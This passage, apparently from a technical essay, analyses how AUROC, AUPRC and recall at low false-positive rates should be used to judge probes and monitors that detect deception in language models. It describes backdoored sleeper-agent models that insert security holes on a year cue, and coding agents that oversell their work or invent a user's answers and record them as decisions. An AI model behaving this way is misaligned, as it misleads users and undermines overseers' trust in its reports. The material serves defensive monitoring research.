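The probe behind Curve I ranks more than half the positives very high but ranks the rest poorly. On average, 374 negatives outscore a positive on Curve I, compared with 250 on Curve II, so Curve II has the higher AUROC. But Curve II has few positives at the very top, and with 100 negatives for every positive, its precision stays low. When deception is rare, whether Curve I's probe is the better one depends on what the monitor is for.

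### The floor under AUPRC

The worst possible probe ranks every honest response above every deceptive one. Its AUROC is 0 at any prevalence, but its AUPRC is above 0. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) derived this minimum AUPRC in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*.

By the time this probe reaches a recall of *r*, it has flagged all the honest responses, which are a share 1 − π of the test set, and deceptive ones amounting to a share π*r*. Its precision is π*r* / (1 − π + π*r*). No probe can do worse at that recall, because there are no more honest responses to flag by mistake. The area under this curve from *r* = 0 to *r* = 1 is

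minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Prevalence | Minimum AUPRC | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 |

When deception is rare, the floor is close to half the prevalence and hardly matters. In a balanced test set, nearly a third of the possible area comes free. (With few deceptive responses, the minimum for average precision is somewhat higher than the formula gives. Three deceptive responses below seven honest ones score 0.22.)

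The lowest possible AUPRC and the random baseline both depend on prevalence, so the same AUPRC can indicate a bad detector on one test set and a good one on another. Boyd and colleagues describe a film database where one task has a prevalence close to 50% and another about 5%. An AUPRC of 0.4 is worse than guessing on the first task and reasonably good on the second.

They also scored a single model, trained to predict who advises whom in a university department, on two versions of one test set. Its AUPRC was 0.851 on the version with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and 0.330 on the original, which had 24 negatives for each positive. A reader who saw only those two scores would probably think they came from two very different models.

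Researchers choose how many honest and deceptive responses go into a deception test set, so its prevalence can easily reflect that choice rather than how often models deceive. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) warns that in such cases the precision-recall curve does not properly represent the population in which the classifier will work. The difference between an AUPRC of 0.9 on one deception dataset and 0.6 on another may be due entirely to the proportions of honest and deceptive responses in each.

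### Attempts to correct for prevalence

Boyd and colleagues suggest subtracting the minimum possible AUPRC and dividing by one minus that minimum, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes the area that even the worst ranking gets, but the score still depends on prevalence. For the model of university advisers, the rescaling changes 0.851 and 0.330 to 0.785 and 0.316.

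A simpler correction divides AUPRC by the prevalence. The result, normalized AUPRC, is about 1 for a random ranking, and a value of 3 means three times the random baseline. Its maximum is 1 divided by the prevalence, so a perfect probe scores 2 on a balanced test set and 100 at a prevalence of 1%. A score of 2 could therefore come from a perfect probe or a poor one. Boyd and colleagues object to any normalization by the random baseline because the range of possible scores still depends on prevalence.

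Flach and Kull change the axes instead. They start from the F1 score, a common way to combine precision and recall at one threshold, which is the harmonic mean of the two (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). They argue that anyone who combines the two that way shouldn't then take ordinary averages of precision, which is what the area under a precision-recall curve does. Their remedy is to rescale both quantities through their reciprocals, so that the prevalence becomes 0 and a perfect value stays at 1:

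precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

A precision-recall-gain curve plots precision gain against recall gain and leaves out negative values. Straight-line interpolation between points is valid on these axes, and a monitor that flags everything falls in the same corner at any prevalence. The area under the curve determines the expected F1 score, rescaled in the same way as precision and recall, over a particular distribution of thresholds.

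The new area still depends on prevalence, through recall gain. Williams shows that recall gain simplifies to 1 + *r*(1 − 1/recall), where *r* depends on prevalence, while precision gain simplifies to 1 − (false-positive rate / recall), which doesn't involve prevalence. When deception is rare, recall gain is close to 1 for almost any useful recall. At a prevalence of 0.1%, recalls between 0.1% and 1% take up the first 90% of the horizontal axis, and recalls from 1% to 100% share the last 10%. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, call the area "hardly usable" in extremely imbalanced settings.

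The ten-response ranking shows how each correction behaves when every honest response becomes ten:

| Measure | 7 honest responses | 70 honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average precision | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Average precision, rescaled from its floor | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Average precision divided by prevalence | 2.4 | 10.2 |
| Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | 0.68 | 0.97 |

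Precision-recall-gain and division by prevalence both overcorrect, making the probe look much better even though its ranking is exactly as good as before. In the last row, the single deceptive response at the top of the ranking accounts for over 90% of the horizontal axis.

Leaving out negative gains causes another problem. The precision-recall-gain curve starts where recall equals the prevalence, so on a balanced test set it leaves out every threshold that catches less than half of the deceptive responses. A monitor that must produce very few false positives may have to use one of those thresholds. Flach and Kull give an example in which the omission changes which of two models scores higher on the same data. Logistic regression had the higher AUPRC, 0.773 against 0.724, but the other model had the larger area under the precision-recall-gain curve, 0.714 against 0.687, because that curve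 left out the second model's poor performance at the top of the ranking. Across 886 classification tasks with 30 models each, the best model by AUPRC differed from the best by area under the precision-recall-gain curve 24% of the time, and from the best by AUROC 29% of the time.

Recomputing precision at a common prevalence is a more direct solution. Siblini and colleagues choose a reference prevalence and weight the false positives as if the test set had that prevalence, which is equivalent to using the corresponding *r* in Williams's formula. With a reference prevalence of 3/73, the original ten responses give an average precision of 0.42 without any copying. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) similarly recommends building a test set that gives accurate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate, then calculating a precision-recall curve for each prevalence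 of interest.

This makes AUPRCs from different test sets comparable with respect to prevalence, but the honest responses may still differ in kind. It also increases the influence of each honest response. At a reference prevalence of 0.1%, each of the seven in the example would count as about 428. The reference prevalence affects the ranking of probes as well as their scores. On four highly imbalanced datasets, Siblini and colleagues found that setting it to 50% produced a ranking of models closer to AUROC's than to ordinary AUPRC's.

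### Normalized AUPRC for tool-calling errors

Yeats and colleagues report AUPRC divided by prevalence alongside AUROC. Their probes detect incorrect tool calls, not deception, but the study is useful here because it includes the error rates needed to interpret the normalized scores.

The study tested 18 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 750 examples each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of whether models call software functions correctly. For each model, it trained a separate logistic-regression probe at every fifth layer, using the activation of the last token in the tool call. It held out 30% of the examples for testing and excluded the models with the highest error rates from the main analysis. For most of the remaining models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 and a normalized AUPRC above 3.5 at most layers.

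A value of 3.5 corresponds to a different AUPRC for each model, depending on how many calls the model got wrong. Falcon3-7B-Instruct got 16% of its calls wrong, so 3.5 corresponds to an AUPRC of 0.56, and the highest possible value is 6.25. For watt-tool-70B, which got 8.8% wrong, 3.5 corresponds to an AUPRC of 0.31, and the highest possible value is 11.4.

This complicates one of the main findings, that probes work better on larger models. Yeats and colleagues report that probes on the 70-billion-parameter models scored higher than those on models with around 8 billion, by an average of about 0.06 in AUROC and 2 in normalized AUPRC. But the larger models also made fewer errors, so their maximum normalized AUPRC averaged about 9.2, compared with 7.0 for the smaller ones. If every probe had reached half of its maximum, those on the larger models would still have scored 1.1 higher on average.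 The difference in AUROC is better evidence for the finding, because the error rate alone can't produce it.

The most extreme case is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models left out of the main analysis. Its probes had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes-3, a model built from the same base and trained further for tool use. Hermes-3 got 16% of its calls wrong, while Llama got 47% wrong. At that error rate, even a perfect probe on Llama would have had a normalized AUPRC of only 2.1, whereas probes on most of the other models exceeded 3.5.

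## Whether rare deception makes AUPRC the better measure

Many machine-learning papers recommend AUPRC over AUROC whenever positives are rare. Applied to deception probes, the argument runs as follows:

1. In real use, only a small share of a model's responses are deceptive.
2. When deception is rare, most of the responses that a monitor flags are honest, even if the probe has a high AUROC.
3. AUPRC falls when most flags are false, but AUROC does not.
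4. Researchers should therefore prefer AUPRC.

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, makes the usual case against AUROC, which is that a low false-positive rate can still mean many false positives when negatives are plentiful. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for imbalanced data, adds that a large improvement on the rare class may barely change AUROC, citing a 2015 study by Saito and Rehmsmeier.

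People who work on AI monitoring have received the same advice. One forum post reported very high AUROCs for monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A commenter asked for the base rate, expecting perhaps 90 or 95% of the examples to be honest, and recommended AUPRC if the share was that high. The writers replied that every dataset was half scheming and half honest.

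That reply answered the question, but it doesn't show how well the monitors would perform in deployment. If only one response in a thousand is scheming in deployment, an AUPRC computed on data where half the responses are scheming reflects that rarity no better than AUROC does.

### How often models deceive

Published rates of deception vary widely, and only some are low enough to call rare. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code for people. One behaviour it counts is overselling, which means giving a reasonable user the impression that the work is more complete or better tested than the agent's own records support, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. A language model judged each session, and a second model then tried to argue against every case the first had called severe.

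Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. With milder cases included, the rates were 34.7% and 5.7%.

The definition covers both mild and severe cases. In a mild case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. The agent had written the link itself, so it had some reason to think the link was there. In a severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent invented a choice for each one and saved them all as the user's decisions. Of the two, only the severe case looks like a knowing falsehood. However, the judge may have missed some deception, because Transluce found that omissions are harder to catch than false claims.

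In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on tasks that included some pressure to mislead, such as a threat to the agent's future or a corrupted file. Excluding runs on which their auditor reached no decision, it judged none of Claude Opus 5's 472 runs deceptive, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's, and 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's (114 of 459). These rates are poor estimates of deception in ordinary use because the pressure was meant to tempt the models. Claude Opus 5's true rate may also be above zero, since a model that deceives in 0.6% of runs would produce no cases in 472 runs about one time in twenty.

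Prevalence also depends on whether a monitor scores whole runs or individual turns. Across all runs of the nine models, the auditor found deception in 10.4%, and runs averaged 16 turns. If each deceptive run contained only one misleading turn, about 0.65% of turns would be deceptive.

Serious deception is probably rare in ordinary use, at around 1% or less. Much lower rates, such as one in ten thousand, may well occur, but a study of a few thousand sessions couldn't measure them. In coding sessions, the rate is much higher if deception is defined broadly.

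### Bayes' rule and the sleeper-agent probe

An older probe with a very high AUROC shows how rarity affects precision. In 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested probes on sleeper agents, models trained to switch to harmful behaviour on a cue. The main model was equivalent to Claude 2. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The probe had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would insert security holes.

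The researchers built the probe from two short texts. In both, the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They set the probe's direction to the "yes" activation minus the "no" activation, both taken at the last token in a middle layer, and scored each test prompt at its last token too. Neither text mentioned the year or code, yet the AUROC was above 99%.

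Anthropic warns that training the sleeper agents may have made their two modes unusually easy to tell apart, and leaves open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive on its own. The probe is useful here because *All of Monte M's Comments + Replies* gives its recall at low false-positive rates. Recall is 25.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 89.5% at 1% and 96.8% at 5%. These figures come from a forum reply rather than the post, but Monte M almost certainly co-wrote the post, because other comments by Monte M mention updating it and running follow-up experiments.

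The probe does worse at the very top of the ranking than its AUROC suggests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it catches about a quarter of the dangerous prompts. If the scores of safe and dangerous prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch 58% at that rate.

Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are correct, given these rates and a prevalence. Williams's formula for precision is one form of the rule. Suppose a monitor reads a million prompts, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and uses the threshold with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 895 of the dangerous prompts and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones, so only 895 of its 10,885 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

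| Prevalence | Precision at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 72% | 47% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 8% | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The probe and its AUROC are the same in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, raising the threshold to move from the 1% column to the 0.1% column increases precision from 8% to 20%, but it also increases the share of dangerous prompts that the monitor misses from 11% to 74%.

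Recall divided by the false-positive rate gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is dangerous. At the 1% threshold, that factor is about 89. If one prompt in 90 (about 1.1%) is dangerous, a flag raises the odds from 1:89 to about even. At lower prevalence, most flags are false.

The claim that most flags are false is therefore true at some of the measured rates of deception but not at others. A probe for overselling with the sleeper-agent probe's recall at a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 62% in SWE-chat if only severe cases counted as positives, and 98% if all overselling did. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures would be 8% and 84%. A real probe's precision on severe cases would probably be lower than these figures, because milder cases would then count as negatives and many of them would get high scores.

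### Reading one score and comparing two

AUPRC reflects this fall in precision when the test set is as imbalanced as the data in use. The sleeper-agent probe's three published points put bounds on its AUPRC, because the false-positive rate can only rise as the threshold drops. Its AUPRC is at least 0.96 with equal numbers of safe and dangerous prompts, and at most 0.49 when 0.1% of prompts are dangerous. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) reports a similar drop on simulated scores. When positives fell from half of the test set to 1% and the score distributions stayed the same, average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, while AUROC stayed at 0.866.

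*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), which predicts complications from blood tests, reports both measures because a model can have a high AUROC but low precision among its top-ranked patients, and only average precision shows this. This is a fair point, since a reader who sees only an AUROC of 0.99 could easily expect most flags to be correct.

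However, a low AUPRC is also easy to misread. The 0.354 on the simulated data looks poor, but a random ranking would have scored about 0.011. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of detecting a rare heart condition, describes the effect of class imbalance on AUPRC as "a sensitivity property, not a ceiling", since a perfect ranking still scores 1.

AUPRC also differs from the precision an operator will see, because it averages precision over every level of recall, while a monitor runs at one threshold. Anyone with the ROC curve and an estimate of prevalence can calculate the precision at that threshold, as in the table above. This works even when half the test set is deceptive, as in the forum exchange, where AUPRC computed on the unadjusted data would have been of very little use for judging performance on rare scheming. The calculation is reliable only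 if the honest responses in the test set resemble those in use.

The argument has a bigger gap when the task is to choose between two probes. Its premises show that rarity lowers AUPRC, but not that AUPRC ranks the better probe first. Rarity lowers the AUPRC of every imperfect probe, and lower scores don't make the ranking more accurate. The complaint in *VAE-Inf* that AUROC changes only slightly has the same gap. A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 still ranks above one with 0.99, even though the difference looks small.

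*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) is more relevant because it compares how the two measures rank competing methods for predicting missing connections in a network. With ten negatives for each positive, the AUROC and AUPRC rankings differed considerably on many of the networks, and the study recommends AUPRC or precision at a single threshold. The choice of measure therefore matters, but the disagreement alone can't show which ranking is correct, since that depends on what the predictions are for.

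### Which corrections each measure rewards

McDermott and colleagues argue that the claim about rarity is simply wrong, and that what separates the two measures is which mistakes they reward a model for correcting. Their formula for AUROC averages the false-positive rates (FPR) at the deceptive responses' scores. Their formula for AUPRC first divides each of those rates by the share of all responses flagged there, which they call the firing rate, and multiplies by 1 − π, the share of responses that are honest. For the ranking D H D H H D H H H H, the terms are:

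| Threshold at | FPR | Share flagged | FPR / share flagged | Multiplied by 1 − π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First D | 0 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second D | 1/7 | 3/10 | 10/21 | 1/3 |
| Third D | 3/7 | 6/10 | 5/7 | 1/2 |

By Bayes' rule, the last column is the share of flags that are false, which equals 1 minus precision. Subtracting that column's average from 1 gives the average precision, 0.72, and subtracting the FPR column's average from 1 gives the AUROC, 17/21.

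Correcting the upper of the two mistakes in this ranking raises average precision to 0.83, while correcting the lower raises it only to 0.76, because of the division by the firing rate. Either correction raises AUROC to 0.857. Each swap removes one false positive, but the upper swap raises precision from 2/3 to 1 at the second D, while the lower swap raises it only from 3/6 to 3/5 at the third.

AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking even when a test set has equal numbers of deceptive and honest responses. This is why McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on the intended use, not on class imbalance.

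That conclusion needs a qualification, because the firing rate itself depends on prevalence. If each honest response in the example is replaced with ten copies, moving the second D above the ten honest responses just ahead of it raises average precision from 0.42 to 0.70. Moving the third D above the ten just ahead of it raises average precision only to 0.43. The upper correction used to increase average precision about three times as much as the lower one, and now increases it about 21 times as much, although both still raise AUROC to 0.857. Rarity therefore greatly strengthens AUPRC's existing emphasis on the top of the ranking. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision is below 50% at any threshold with a false-positive rate above 0.1%, so AUPRC depends mostly on a very small fraction of responses at the top.

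A defender of AUPRC could reply that this is an advantage, because when deception is rare, people will look only at the top of the ranking. This is the best version of the argument, but it also makes an assumption about how people will use the monitor. That assumption can be false when deception is rare and true when deception is common.

To study how the claim spread, McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most frequent citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative under imbalance. They don't say that the area under it is the better summary. Readers can use the curve to find the region relevant to a particular use, but the area averages over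 all regions.

The count is evidence about citation habits, not about whether the claim is true. McDermott and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss the concern that AUROC looks misleadingly high on rare events. They argue that how high a single score is doesn't matter, since evaluation should reward the right improvements. That is correct for comparing probes, but someone deciding whether to switch on a particular monitor needs to know how many of its flags will be false.

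### Common lies and rare lies

McDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about a test set with two groups, each containing positives and negatives. Suppose the model's probabilities are calibrated in one group. As positives in that group become rarer, the chance that the most valuable correction for AUPRC lies entirely within the other group approaches 1. A calibrated model gives low probabilities to nearly everything in a group with hardly any positives, so that group's mistakes sit low in the ranking, where correcting them raises AUPRC only slightly.

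The theorem was meant for groups of people, such as patients, but the groups could also be kinds of task. For example, agents might often oversell their work in coding sessions but very rarely lie about having disabled a safety check. Choosing probes by AUPRC could then improve the detection of overselling but not of lies about safety checks, which matter more.

Similar behaviour appears when different kinds of lie are compared with the same honest responses. Suppose a test set has 10,000 honest responses, 90 common lies and 10 rare ones. A probe scores the common lies just below the top 1% of honest responses, and the rare lies below half of the honest responses. Researchers could improve the probe by either moving the common lies above every honest response or moving the rare lies up until only 5% of honest responses outscore them.

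| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.941 | 0.26 |
| Common lies moved to the top | 0.950 | 0.90 |
| Rare lies moved to just below the top 5% | 0.986 | 0.28 |

The second improvement raises AUROC more, while the first raises average precision far more. A monitor that flags 1% of responses would benefit only from the first. A monitor that can flag 6%, and is meant mainly to catch the rare lies, would catch all ten of them with the second improvement and none with the first.

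McDermott and colleagues tested the effect in simulations where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positives. At each of 50 steps, they made the single correction that most improved the chosen measure. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly within the 5% group, while choosing by AUROC improved it about equally in both. In a more realistic version, they picked the best of 15 small random reshufflings of the scores at each step. Choosing by AUPRC then made the ranking within the 1% group worse than at the start.

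The evidence from real data is weaker. The experiments used four public datasets, including hospital records and predictions of reoffending, with groups defined by sex and race. Results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence, and AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more as the gap widened. The theorem assumes perfect calibration in the lower-prevalence group, but deception probes often produce scores that aren't probabilities. A probe that responded most strongly to the rare lies would also rank them near the top and avoid the bias against them. Whichever measure researchers use, a separate score for each kind of lie would show whether a probe misses the rare ones.

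### The cost of a miss

The choice of threshold depends on what errors cost as well as on how rare deception is. If a missed deception costs *C*ₘ and a false alarm costs *C*ₐ, the expected cost per response is

π × (1 − recall) × *C*ₘ + (1 − π) × false-positive rate × *C*ₐ.

Prevalence (π) and the cost of a miss (*C*ₘ) appear only as a product in the first term. If deception is ten times rarer but ten times more damaging, the best threshold barely changes. Rarity alone therefore doesn't determine which part of the ranking matters, because that also depends on *C*ₘ.

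The sleeper-agent probe provides enough numbers to see how far the best threshold can move. In a million prompts with 1,000 dangerous ones, lowering the threshold from a false-positive rate of 1% to one of 5% catches 73 more dangerous prompts and causes 39,960 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss costs at least 544 times as much as a false alarm. The same calculation for each step gives:

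| A miss costs as much as | Cheapest option | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 false alarms | Flag nothing | none |
| 4 to 14 | 0.1% false-positive rate | 20% |
| 14 to 544 | 1% false-positive rate | 8% |
| 544 to about 29,700 | 5% false-positive rate | 1.9% |
| More than that | Flag everything | 0.1% |

If checking a false alarm takes five minutes, checking 544 of them takes about 45 hours. A security hole in software that people already use can easily do more harm than losing that time. So it may make sense to run this monitor even at a precision of 1.9%, where about 98 of every 100 flags are false.

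Doing well there adds almost nothing to AUPRC. The 73 extra prompts make up 7.3% of the dangerous ones and contribute about 0.07 to AUROC, but less than 0.007 to AUPRC at this prevalence. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC when misses are serious, as in early screening for cancer, and AUPRC when false positives are the bigger problem and no group needs protection, as in choosing candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

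When missing a lie does serious harm, AUROC is a better measure than AUPRC, but neither suits the purpose well. Corrections to the ranking at low scores should then count more than other corrections, and AUROC counts them all equally. A probe could raise its AUROC by reordering only the highest-scoring responses and still miss exactly the same lies at the threshold in use.

### A fixed review budget

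Reviewers can often check only a limited number of flags. A team with time for 50 reviews a day will read the 50 highest-scoring responses, however serious a missed deception would be. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* uses average precision as its main measure because a screening tool works from the top of a ranked list, and it also reports AUROC. The advice to use AUROC for screening assumes a programme that must miss as few patients as possible, while this paper assumes one that can follow up only a few.

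*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, compares two of the models it tested, with AUROCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, for a hypothetical team that receives a million cases a month, of which 1% are positive. The model with the higher AUROC does worse when the team's review capacity is smallest. The paper advises counting the outcomes directly, using the team's own decision rule, prevalence and costs.

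Direct counting is better than AUPRC, because AUPRC can also be higher for the worse probe when the budget is small. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are deceptive. Probe A ranks 10 deceptive responses at the top and the other 9,990 responses in random order. Probe B ranks all 100 deceptive responses in the top 300, in random order.

| | AUROC | Average precision | Caught in 10 reviews | Caught in 300 reviews |
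|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.55 | 0.11 | 10 | about 13 |
| Probe B | 0.99 | 0.35 | about 3 | 100 |

AUROC and average precision both favour Probe B, which is the better choice for a team that can review 300 responses. With ten reviews, Probe A catches three times as many deceptive responses as Probe B. Average precision gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, but most of its value here comes from deceptive responses ranked too low for a team with ten reviews to reach.

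*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for tasks that cap the share of flags that are false. AUROC does not control this share, because when negatives are abundant, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false positives than true positives. AUPRC averages precision over levels of recall, including levels at which the share exceeds the cap. The paper's own measure starts from the highest recall a classifier can reach within the cap.

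## Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of deceptive responses that a probe catches at the threshold where it flags a chosen share of honest ones, such as 1%. It is the height of the ROC curve at that rate. Like AUROC, it doesn't change with prevalence as long as the responses within each class stay the same. Williams's formula uses this recall, the false-positive rate and the prevalence to calculate precision, which AUROC and prevalence alone don't determine.

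The ten-response example, D H D H H D H H H H, has seven honest responses, so one false positive gives a false-positive rate of 14%. With a limit of 1%, the monitor can't flag any honest responses, and its recall is 1/3. With a limit of 15%, it can flag one, and its recall rises to 2/3.

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve between two chosen false-positive rates, so it covers a range of thresholds instead of one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) relates it to a 1989 paper by McClish. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) gives the medical reason for restricting the range. Screening tests need a very low false-positive rate, while a diagnostic test for a fatal disease may allow a slightly higher one if its recall is very high.

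Between false-positive rates of 0 and 2/7, the area under the curve for the ten responses consists of two columns, each 1/7 wide, with heights 1/3 and 2/3. Their total area is (1/3 + 2/3) × 1/7 = 1/7. Dividing by the width of the range, 2/7, gives the average recall over that range, 1/2. Published values can look very small without this division. Over false-positive rates from 0 to 1%, a perfect probe has a partial AUROC of 0.01 and a random ranking has one of about 0.00005.

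*Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) cites many proposals that set both a lower and an upper limit on the false-positive rate. For a deception monitor, the lower limit can be zero, because a very low false-positive rate is no reason to reject a probe. The evaluator still has to choose the upper limit.

### A proposal from privacy research

One forum user, responding to Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, asked researchers who publish classifiers for misalignment to report recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. Anthropic's probes had AUROCs between 97% and 99%, too close together for a useful comparison. The published plots zoomed in on false-positive rates up to 5%, but readers could estimate recall from them only at 1%, not at 0.1%. Monte M replied with the missing values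 and a log-log plot.

The post took its reasoning from research on membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only Attack A seriously breaches anyone's privacy. AUROC hardly reflects that breach, since Attack A's value is barely above 0.5.

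They also tested a simple attack on an image classifier. The attack classifies an image as training data if the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, is low for that image. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, it was right only 48% of the time, and its recall was no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. It was good at recognizing images that were not in the training data.

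Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, with recall at a false-positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001% as an optional summary. They prefer this to precision and recall because the prevalence of members is often unknown. Researchers in their field still follow this practice. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) calls the log-scale curve the best way to analyse an attack. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports recall at low false-positive rates and partial AUROC. It argues that partial AUROC is more stable because it combines several thresholds.

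The analogy between privacy attacks and deception is only partly right. As the forum post argues, rare events matter a lot in both fields. But a privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people and loses little by missing the rest, whereas a monitor that catches only one lie in a thousand, even with certainty, misses the other 999. Where missed lies do serious harm, the low false-positive end of the ROC curve may not be the part that matters.

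The analogy works better if one confirmed lie is enough to make a developer investigate a model. A monitor with a recall of 20% would catch at least one of ten lies 89% of the time, if it caught or missed each independently. The real figure is probably lower, because a model's lies in similar situations are likely to get similar scores.

Plotting an ROC curve on logarithmic axes makes low false-positive rates easier to see. Rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of an ordinary axis, but half the width of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.01% to 100%. When both axes are logarithmic, the curve for a random ranking is still a straight diagonal, but the area under a curve is no longer its AUROC. A logarithmic recall axis suits privacy attacks better than deception monitors, because the step from 0.5% to 1% recall takes up as much room as the step from 50% to 100%. For a monitor, it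 would be better to use a logarithmic scale only for the false-positive rate.

### False positives per turn, recall per run

Zhang and colleagues' probes for AgentDecept show how much recall can vary within the range the forum post recommends. The probes were meant to detect deception in runs by Google's Gemini models, whose activations are not public. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with public weights, and read its activations at layer 27. This tests whether a model reading the transcript represents the deception, not whether the agent represented it while deceiving.

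The three probes were separate logistic regressions, each trained for one type of deception that the auditor looks for: false claims, omissions or evasive wording. Real omissions and evasions were scarce, so another Gemini model wrote additional pairs of deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 templates. A combined detector flagged a run if any probe's score crossed its threshold.

| | False claims | All three types |
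|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and honest runs | 37 and 295 | 39 and 293 |
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| Recall at 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| Recall at 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The probe for false claims has an AUROC of 0.979 and catches 7 of the 37 deceptive runs at the strictest threshold and all 37 at the loosest. Recall here is measured over whole runs, but the false-positive rate is measured over neutral turns, and a run contains 16 turns on average. Because a run's score is its highest token score, a false alarm on any turn flags the whole run. If false alarms were independent, a false-positive rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Rates of 2% and 5% would flag about 28% and 56%.

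If the AUROC compares whole runs, it suggests that the first two of these estimates are too high. The test set has 37 deceptive and 295 honest runs, which form 10,915 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.979 means that the honest run scores higher in only about 229 of them. At the 1% threshold, the probe misses 30 deceptive runs, and every honest run it flags outscores all 30. It can therefore flag at most 7 honest runs, or 2.4%, whereas assuming independence gives 44. At the 2% threshold, it misses 16 deceptive runs, so it can flag at most 14 honest runs.

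Either the false alarms cluster in a few runs, or the neutral turns that set the threshold scored higher than the turns in the 295 honest runs. Clustering is plausible because turns in the same run share a task and much of their text. Recall is 100% at the 5% threshold, so the AUROC puts no limit on the share of honest runs flagged there. That share could be close to 5% or more than half, which makes the recall very hard to interpret. Setting the threshold using each honest run's highest score would measure both recall and false positives per run.

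A similar mix-up affected a widely cited result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported that their instruction-pair probe had a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. By the published description, the threshold should flag 1% of control responses, each scored by the mean of its token scores. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the control responses and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on whole responses, recall on a test set of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%.

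The corrected threshold must be higher than the original one. This can happen if a few short responses have high average scores, because they make up a small share of the tokens but each counts as one response. The correction doesn't change any response's score, so the probe's AUROC stays the same.

### Which honest responses set the threshold

"Recall at a 1% false-positive rate" can refer to two measurements. Researchers may set the threshold on control responses, which have nothing to do with deception, or on honest responses from the same kind of task as the lies.

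Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. It sets the threshold so that a probe flags 1% of a model's control responses, which are its responses to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Control responses are easy to collect and probably resemble most of what a deployed monitor would read, but they don't show how a probe scores an honest model that is under pressure to lie.

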